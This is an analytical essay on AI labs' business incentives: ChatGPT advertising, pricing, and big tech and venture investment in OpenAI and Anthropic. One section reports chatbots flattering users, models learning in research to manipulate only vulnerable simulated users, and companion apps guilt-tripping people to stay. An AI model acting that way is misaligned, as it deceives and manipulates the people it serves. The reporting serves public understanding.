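A flat fee gives a company a reason to limit use, which Facebook, which sells advertising, has never had. In any one month, the most profitable subscriber is one who hardly uses the product. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than the company had expected. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers, some of whom were running its coding tool around the clock. It said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its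 models.

This restraint is weaker over the long term. A subscriber who rarely opens ChatGPT will probably cancel, so OpenAI wants people to use it often enough to feel it is worth the fee. Free users may subscribe later, and a large audience impresses investors. A company competing for users may therefore accept a loss on each answer to keep people from trying a rival's chatbot.

Usage-based pricing also removes the seller's reason to limit use, since the seller earns money from every extra answer and would earn more from a model that writes more than it needs to. But the buyers are mostly businesses, which, unlike people scrolling through a free feed, get a bill and have a reason to check it.

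With advertising, the result depends on whether a is larger than c, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. As chips and models improve, c falls for any given quality of answer, so a free conversation needs less advertising to cover its cost.

Developers can train a chatbot to hold people's attention. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did so at Chai, an app for talking to fictional characters. They trained a model to predict which replies would keep a person talking, had the chatbot draft several replies, and sent the one the model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation grew by up to 70%, and over 30% more users kept coming back.

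### How ChatGPT came to carry advertisements

Altman said at Harvard in May 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. By January 2026 he was defending it, citing the cost of running AI systems and the many users who would rather not pay, as Storyboard18 reported.

Before OpenAI showed any advertisements, Fidji Simo promised in the company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would always offer a way to avoid advertisements. During its test of advertisements, OpenAI would show none to users it believed to be under 18 and none near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

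The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to advertisements. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. Free users could opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. This fits the arithmetic above, because a free user who sees no advertisements costs OpenAI just as much per answer but brings in no revenue.

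OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. On 31 August, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers. The number of advertisers in late August was 20,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI put the total number of countries at 89, and The Information put it at 83. The higher figure is probably right, since The Information counted 63 countries in September and the expansion added 26.

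The latest figure for ChatGPT's advertising revenue is $3 billion a year, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). This is an annualised rate, projected from a short period to twelve months. The period included Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days for online shopping, so the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion is a better guide.

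Even the higher figure, $3 billion, is small for an audience of 1.2 billion weekly users. It comes to $2.50 per user a year, while Meta earned more than $50 in 2025 for each person who used its apps daily. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT users pay for plans without advertisements, but it suggests that OpenAI has a lot of room to show more advertisements or charge more for each one.

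### How the system chooses an advertisement

In October OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses these to find advertisements with similar meanings. A language model OpenAI trained for the task also reads the chat and suggests candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system considers what the user wants across several messages, not just the latest one, and runs an auction among advertisers.

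The advertising service runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in it does not delay a reply. The separation also makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but OpenAI could still train later models to hold the kind of conversations that happen to sell more advertising.

This way of selling is closer to Google's search advertising than to Facebook's feed. A search engine earns most when someone wants to buy something and clicks on an advertisement, even if the visit lasts ten seconds. One conversation about which mattress to buy would be worth more to OpenAI than hours of idle chat. If the business develops this way, OpenAI will have a stronger incentive to encourage shopping and learn more about each user than to prolong sessions. Zuboff's complaint would then apply to ChatGPT better than Harris's.

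John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, doesn't think OpenAI is simply repeating it. But he writes in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) that Altman and his colleagues are clearly "hoping for a sequel".

OpenAI's advertising has also moved beyond a labelled box under an answer. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement and that run on behalf of a business (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it planned picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that new software connections make it easier for advertisers to send data to OpenAI about which people later bought something.

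None of these changes clearly breaks OpenAI's January promises. Advertisers send the purchase data to OpenAI, whereas the promise concerned data sent from OpenAI to advertisers. OpenAI still says it keeps advertisements out of sensitive conversations. Its October announcement cited WeightWatchers and a wellness brand as successful advertisers. The rules allow this because they restrict which conversations can include advertisements and do not exclude every company that sells something related to health, though a user worried about their weight may not see much difference.

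### Hitzig's argument and OpenAI's answer

Hitzig, the researcher who compared OpenAI with Facebook, resigned on the day the test began, after two years of working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run. She objects that OpenAI could manipulate people if it uses what they have told ChatGPT to sell advertising. People have told it about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly, she argues, because they thought the chatbot had "no ulterior agenda".

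She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but, with Facebook in mind, doubted that later versions would, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). She also wrote that OpenAI was already optimising for engagement and making the chatbot more flattering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

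Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Profits from business customers could pay for free users, an independent body could have real power over how the company uses conversations, or a trust or cooperative could control the data with a legal duty to its users. Only the first depends on profits, and it would be hard for OpenAI to adopt now. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the company's latest quarter, so OpenAI has no profits to spend on free users. Advertising doesn't cover the loss, since $3 billion a year is only $750 million a quarter.

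Altman defended advertising that month in reply to Anthropic, not Hitzig. Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials in which sales pitches interrupted private conversations with a chatbot, and Altman said that OpenAI would "obviously never" run advertisements in the way the commercials showed. According to AIChief, he called Anthropic dishonest, accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people", and said that OpenAI was committed to free access. Free access is a real benefit, and Hitzig wants it too, but she asks what will keep OpenAI within its limits once breaking them would be profitable.

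In March OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the advertisements. These results don't count against Hitzig, who had predicted that OpenAI would behave well with the first version. Ten months after her resignation, OpenAI's written principles still stand, but its advertising has expanded to more formats and countries and uses more data. Her warning about later versions would come true if, for example, OpenAI removed the free opt-out, allowed advertisements beside conversations about illness, or judged the people who train its models by advertising revenue. Outsiders would notice the first two changes but might never learn of the third, which is the best argument for the independent oversight she wants.

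OpenAI's promise about time spent is also narrower than it sounds. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It treats a return visit as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits often are such a sign, but social networks counted daily visits for the same reason.

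### Where each lab's revenue comes from

The five labs differ greatly in how much they depend on advertising.

| Lab | Main revenue | Share from advertising | Advertising and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions, business customers and usage-based access | About 4% to 6% in late 2026 | In ChatGPT since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Mostly business customers, much of it usage-based; also subscriptions | None | None in Claude |
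| Google DeepMind | Funded by Alphabet | Nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2025 | In the AI answers of Google Search; in January 2026 Demis Hassabis said there were no plans for the Gemini app |
| Meta | Funded by Meta | About 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025 | Chats with Meta AI have helped choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025 |
| xAI | Subscriptions and usage-based access; also funded by SpaceX | A minority, through X | Elon Musk said in August 2025 that X would put advertisements in Grok's answers |

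The estimate for OpenAI divides Friar's two figures by the company's total annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The percentages are approximate because OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by its own method.

Advertising has more influence on ChatGPT than its 5% share in OpenAI's accounts suggests. Most users pay nothing, and advertising is the main way to earn money from them directly, so the team in charge of the free product has a strong reason to care about it. OpenAI's total revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below its own expectations, while advertising was growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes a burst of new tools for advertisers after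 the advertising business had seemed like an afterthought. A company in this position will be tempted to rely on advertising. On the other hand, OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and those customers want finished work more than conversation.

The advertising incentive that critics of big tech describe applies fully to Meta, where what people tell its chatbot helps decide which advertisements they see on its other apps. Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and political views. Google can afford to run the Gemini app without advertisements for years because revenue from search funds it.

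Anthropic has the weakest reason to prolong conversations. When it promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, it argued that a useful conversation may be short and that advertising would reward longer ones. It left open the possibility of changing this policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it did. Its incentive is to sell more computation than a task needs, which would cost companies money but would not encourage teenagers to stay up late talking to a chatbot.

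xAI has used engagement features without needing advertisements. In July 2025 it gave Grok's paying subscribers an animated companion called Ani, who became more intimate as a user's affection score rose. A score that builds up over many conversations gives people a reason to return, much as streaks do on social apps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An episode at OpenAI, nine months before the company announced advertising, is a test of whether a chatbot company can face the pull towards engagement without having advertisers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote, including bad business plans. OpenAI later said that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days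 after the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an update to ChatGPT had made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. During part of its training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and is adjusted to score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to reward agreement, and the company concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

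Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that users in the test were also more likely to come back each day.

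OpenAI sold no advertising at the time, so the second and third steps of the social media account took place without the first. The company measured what users liked, adjusted the model to score higher on that measure, and ended up with a model that flattered them. Unlike a social network, it withdrew the change within days and published an explanation.

Customers can also pull companies towards engagement. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for subscribers. That December, in response to gains by Google's Gemini, Altman told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, and improve ChatGPT. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, he also wanted them to make better use of user signals.

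### Measurements of flattery and engagement-seeking

Researchers have produced the same effect on purpose. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely show up in an average satisfaction score. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in products.

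*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery in real products. It compared people's answers to questions about personal conduct with those of 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

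The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. That gives any company that wants users to return a reason to keep the flattery, whether it sells advertisements or subscriptions. However, the participants only stated their intentions, and the study did not track whether they returned.

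*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for a wider range of manipulative behaviour. The researchers gave 14 models from five companies 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulation, and used other AI models to grade the replies. On average, they found manipulation in 48% of cases. One category, user retention, covered attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot was a friend, and Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of cases. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates overall.

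This ranking is only weak evidence that advertising is to blame, although it fits that explanation. Anyone could download Llama 3, and Meta earned nothing from advertisements inside it. The prompts also encouraged the behaviour, and all the models are now old. *DarkBench* found sycophancy in only 13% of cases, far less than Cheng and colleagues' study would suggest, because it tested for different behaviour.

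In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. This fits the advertising explanation less well, because neither company sold advertising then. A more likely common cause is that both companies trained their models partly on people's judgments of which answer was better.

The clearest evidence of chatbots prolonging conversations comes from companion apps. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes. The apps answered roughly 40% of them with guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or another tactic to delay the user. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger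 rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps studied, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

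## What technology companies get for investing in AI labs

The big tech firms that finance OpenAI and Anthropic are also cloud companies, and they get more than a share of future profits. They can rent computers to the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers for a fee, and report a gain when a lab's value rises. All of this matters to whether the labs inherit big tech's incentives, because a shareholder without votes may still have influence as a supplier or reseller.

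### Amazon and Anthropic

Between 2023 and 2025 Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, in this case at a price fixed in advance. Amazon added $10 billion of preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, which brought its total to $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon had also agreed to provide up to $15 billion more.

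The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so each dollar lent at the lower conversion price was worth almost $40 in stock. At $83 a share, Amazon's 14.6% of the company was worth about $161 billion. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon would gain another $128 billion of stock if it converted the rest of its notes.

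Money then flows back to Amazon, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of the $184 billion in annualized AWS sales that Amazon (2026) reported for the third quarter. Anthropic is a very large customer, but AWS could stay in business without it.

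This income isn't all profit, because Amazon has to build the data centres. AWS's operating profit was about 39% of its sales in the third quarter, based on figures in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). At that margin, Anthropic's commitment would earn Amazon over $40 billion in operating profit in ten years, more than twice what Amazon has invested. The actual profit may be much lower, since a customer this big can usually negotiate a discount.

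Amazon also resells Claude. Many businesses buy it through the AWS account they already have, and Amazon keeps a fee. Google and Microsoft do the same on their own clouds. Sales through the three companies' marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, which implies that it fell to about 40% in the third quarter and that Anthropic's dependence on these resellers may be easing.

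Finally, when new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon can mark up its own stake and count much of the increase as profit. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion this way in the first quarter of 2026, mostly after a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Amazon's gains on private investments reached $62.9 billion in the first nine months, mostly from Anthropic.

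Amazon's gains on Anthropic aren't cash until it sells its stake. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, mainly because it was building so much AI infrastructure. The gains also make its profits erratic. In the third quarter, Amazon's sales rose by 12% but its profit fell slightly, which the company attributed mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that had raised its profit a year earlier.

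Anthropic's rise in value, which Amazon recorded as a gain, produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. The value of what Anthropic owed the noteholders rose with its share price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

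### Google and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google has put about $33 billion into Anthropic, including $10 billion for shares it bought at the listing price. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, which is more per year than it promised Amazon. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported a gain of $117 billion on the stake.

Google's stake is also the kind of hedge Siegler described. When a business chooses Claude over DeepMind's Gemini, Google loses a sale but may still earn something from Anthropic. Amazon also has its own models, Nova, but they matter much less to its business than Gemini does to Google's.

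Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to press reports cited in the Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019. That exclusivity had ended by early 2025, but Microsoft was still entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to the AI Now Institute. They rewrote the deal when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Microsoft's stake of about 27% was then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

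Microsoft's profits have not risen as smoothly with OpenAI's value, because its accounting method required it to record a share of OpenAI's losses. Those losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. OpenAI's reorganisation then gave Microsoft a gain of $7.6 billion the next quarter.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
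|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | $18 billion | About $33 billion | $13.75 billion by October 2024 |
| Stake | 14.6%, worth $161 billion at the listing price | 13.4%, worth $147 billion at the listing price | About 27%, worth some $135 billion in October 2025 |
| Lab's spending commitment | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | About $121.3 billion by July 2033 | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
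| Cloud company's own models | Nova | Gemini | MAI and others |

These pairs overlap more each year. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Amazon invested in OpenAI a few months later. Chipmakers have also invested. According to Zinner (2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. Zinner's newsletter article, *Anthropic After the IPO*, is based on Anthropic's prospectus and was written with a bot.

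### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024, under Khan, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later. They blacked out trade secrets and many names, so readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

The staff confirmed that the cloud companies had obtained more than shares. At least one had a right to be consulted by its partner, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. One lab could not release a new model itself before its partner had it, or sell its own customers a much better version than the one on its partner's cloud. Several agreements also limited what a lab could share with other cloud companies.

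Cloud companies also benefit from what the FTC called circular spending, in which a lab uses a large part of a cloud company's investment to buy that company's services. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was $4 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend at least that much on AWS. If AWS earned the 39% margin mentioned above, Amazon would make about $1.5 billion on those purchases, reducing the cost of its stake to about $2.5 billion. One cloud company wrote that it had little to lose, because it could use or resell the computers if its partner ran out of money.

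The FTC's staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw their investments in AI labs as linked to cloud contracts, and one listed a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership. An unnamed cloud company had told the press that it decided on the two separately.

Circular spending, in which a cloud company's investment comes back to it as revenue, describes the early deals better than the current ones. Amazon's $18 billion investment could pay for only a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Google's $33 billion could pay for little more than a quarter of Anthropic's commitment to Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in a single quarter is also hard to explain as merely cloud companies' money returning to them.

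The findings about what cloud companies learned from their AI partners are harder to dismiss. Cloud companies saw their partners' confidential financial results, and one looked at its partner's revenue trends every week. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing power AI would need. One planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models, and one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own model could compete. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams.

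This is a strong case of an inherited incentive, and it resembles Khan's complaint about Amazon and the sellers on its marketplace. AI labs can protect themselves much better than small shops can, and they had expensive lawyers negotiate these terms. But Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and terms across their platforms, and that what they learn might help their competing products.

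The staff's information ends in September 2024, and the companies have since changed several of the contracts. The report has also led to little action. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair days after it was published, had dissented from part of it. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

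### AI Now's argument from dependence

The AI Now Institute argues that big tech can gamble on AI safely because "the house always wins". Large models need enormous computing power, and labs must rent it from the few companies that can provide it at that scale. Much of what a lab spends on answering users goes to a cloud company, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn money whichever model people prefer.

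AI Now also thinks these companies gain whether computing power is scarce or plentiful. They control the supply when it is scarce, but if it becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the firms that own popular software can add AI to their products at less cost. AI Now cites the market's reaction in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong model that needed far less computing power. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

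Events since then have mostly supported the first part of the argument. Anthropic was a small competitor when Amazon and Google invested, and its success has earned them more than their own models have. More recently, SpaceX, whose own lab makes Grok and competes with Anthropic, began renting chips in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic in 2026. SpaceX can now earn money from Claude even when Grok loses customers to it.

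AI Now goes further and claims that big tech wins even if the AI boom fails. It suggests that the companies could use their data centres for other work or cancel leases, while electricity customers pay for power stations nobody needs. This is much less convincing. Big tech benefits whichever lab succeeds, but only if at least one does. AI Now concedes that firms can't easily adapt buildings designed for AI chips to ordinary computing. Amazon's rent from Anthropic and its stake in Anthropic would also lose value together, because Anthropic couldn't pay $110 billion if it couldn't find customers.

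Cloud companies have a strong interest in the growth of AI as a whole because they earn more when people and businesses run more computation. They have also spent so much on data centres that slow growth would hurt them badly. That is a reason to expect them to press the labs to sell more and release models quickly.

### Whether the money brings control

Their shares in Anthropic give Amazon and Google very little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Class N shares, the kind both companies hold, have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares. Even then, the founders' special share would outweigh all the ordinary shares.

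OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a good test of how much influence an investor can have without board votes. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft heard about it only shortly before the public did. Within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, and the company had signaled that it would hire other OpenAI staff too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

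Microsoft was in a strong position because its agreement with OpenAI let it keep using and developing the lab's technology, it owned the computers, and it could afford to hire almost all of the lab's staff. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The directors therefore risked being left in control of a company with almost no staff, while its former employees continued the same work at Microsoft.

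But Microsoft did not decide the outcome alone. The employees also wanted Altman back, and they had money at stake because many were about to sell shares at a high price. Microsoft used its influence to restore the existing management, not to make ChatGPT more like its own products. It then received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

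It is unclear whether Amazon or Google could do something similar at Anthropic. The FTC's staff found that several partnerships gave cloud companies access to a lab's core technology, sometimes with a right to sell products made from it, but redactions hide the details. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but that nobody has shown them using these rights to pressure it. More simply, a cloud company can serve itself and other customers first when chips are short, a risk Anthropic warns its shareholders about.

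Anthropic has protected itself by using several suppliers. In 2026 it announced that it would take up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, along with the chips from SpaceX. Amazon remains its main provider, but customers can buy Claude on the three largest clouds. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft has ended, and it now also rents from Oracle and Amazon.

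A supplier that tried to bully Anthropic would also damage its own investment. If a dispute cut Anthropic's listing price by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper, or roughly a year and a half of the average rent. Anthropic can also refuse an investor's terms more easily than it could in 2023. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to raise another $117 billion by selling shares.

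Having several suppliers reduces the power of each over a lab, but reduces their power as a group less. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all compete with Anthropic in some way, and a lab that leaves one will probably move to another. If all of them prefer customers who use more computation, Anthropic can't escape that preference by switching, even if they don't conspire. Big tech's investments therefore seem to give it a good deal of influence over how fast the labs grow and where they buy, and much less over what the models do or how they treat users.

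### How independence can increase the pressure

There is a reasonable case that a lab is safer the closer it is to big tech, although critics usually assume the opposite. Google DeepMind can have a bad year without going bankrupt, because search advertising funds it. Its employees also have less to gain from a rushed release than staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have far more of their wealth tied to a single product. Google pays DeepMind's employees partly in Alphabet shares, whose value depends on much more than AI.

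An independent lab that has signed large contracts also has a strong reason to sell more each year, because it has to pay for them. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to spend its savings if it stopped growing. Zinner puts its total commitments, over a much longer period, at roughly $900 billion.

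Going public gives Anthropic another group to satisfy, its stock market investors. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the listing to test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Mowshowitz thinks the effect already shows in the prospectus, where he finds that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is notable because prospectuses usually exaggerate risks.

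A lab with other income can still act hastily. Google had plenty of money when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, yet it hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, because it feared for its search business. Meta's advertising profits allow Zuckerberg to spend heavily on AI for years without earning anything from it, so he can choose to be cautious or to rush. A rich parent company protects a lab from running out of money, but it may also give the lab an old and very profitable business to defend.

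DeepMind and Meta's AI division have less need to put growth ahead of everything else, but their owners can direct them as they like. OpenAI and Anthropic can choose their products more freely, but it is harder for them to slow down. xAI has lost some of its independence and is still under pressure to grow. SpaceX can support it with income from rockets and satellites, but SpaceX now has public shareholders.

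### What venture investors expect

Cloud companies can profit from a lab in several ways, while a venture capital firm can profit only through its shares. The firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and wealthy families, usually for about ten years, and has to return their money with a profit. Most of the young companies it backs will fail or disappoint, so a few must grow enormously.

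Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $200 million. If 12 companies fail and seven only return what the fund put in, the last one has to bring in $530 million, or 53 times the fund's investment in it. A founder content with a modest, steady business is of little use to such a fund. The fund also needs an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing that lets it sell its shares.

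Anthropic's venture investors include Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia, Nolan reports. Some of them did well out of social media:

| Investor | AI labs it has backed | Social media companies it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Spark Capital | Anthropic | Twitter, Tumblr |
| Lightspeed | Anthropic | Snapchat |
| Sequoia | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | YouTube, Instagram |
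| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI | Facebook, Instagram, Twitter |
| Thrive Capital | OpenAI | Instagram |

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008. He is a closer link than the others because a director helps oversee a company, while most investors only own part of it.

This overlap in investors is weak evidence about the labs. The leading venture firms invest in nearly every kind of technology. Sequoia, for example, has backed Apple, Google, Nvidia and many companies that sell software to other businesses. Any lab that raised money in Silicon Valley was therefore likely to share an investor with a social network. The overlap would be almost as common among well-behaved labs as among badly behaved ones, so it should hardly change the estimate of how likely a lab is to behave badly.

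The investors do bring the same demand for growth, but companies can meet it in different ways. Snapchat grew through features such as streaks, which reward friends for exchanging messages every day, while Anthropic grew mainly by selling a coding tool to businesses. Lightspeed invested early in Snapchat and led a large funding round for Anthropic, but there is no sign that it tried to make Claude resemble Snapchat.

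Investors can also demand restraint, though usually for the sake of profit. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter urging Meta to cut its staffing costs by a fifth and spend less on the metaverse, its virtual reality project. Zuckerberg controlled the votes and could have ignored the letter, but Meta announced 11,000 job cuts a few weeks later, after its share price collapsed. When Anthropic announced its last private funding round, it quoted Gerstner as saying the company was in a position to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead".

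By then the round included many investors that are not venture firms. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* names Singapore's state funds GIC and Temasek and the asset managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, among others. Such investors can wait longer than a ten-year fund, but they bought at a $965 billion valuation, which makes sense only if they expect Anthropic to become one of the world's most profitable companies. OpenAI's backers have paid similar prices and have not yet had a chance to sell on the stock market, so they have more reason than Anthropic's early investors to want fast growth in 2027.

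## Founder control and public-benefit structures

Investors' power to make a company grow faster or behave better depends on who holds the votes. In an ordinary listed company, each share has one vote, and shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Investors who lose confidence in a founder running the company can therefore have the founder removed. Dual-class shares let a founder avoid this, and Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic all have some version of them.

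### How a small stake becomes a majority of the votes

Meta's publicly traded shares carry one vote each. Its Class B shares, nearly all of which belong to Mark Zuckerberg, carry ten. If a founder owns a fraction x of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is:

v = 10x / (1 + 9x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with more than about 9% of the company. Zuckerberg owned roughly 13.5% of Meta in 2025, which works out to about 61% of the votes.

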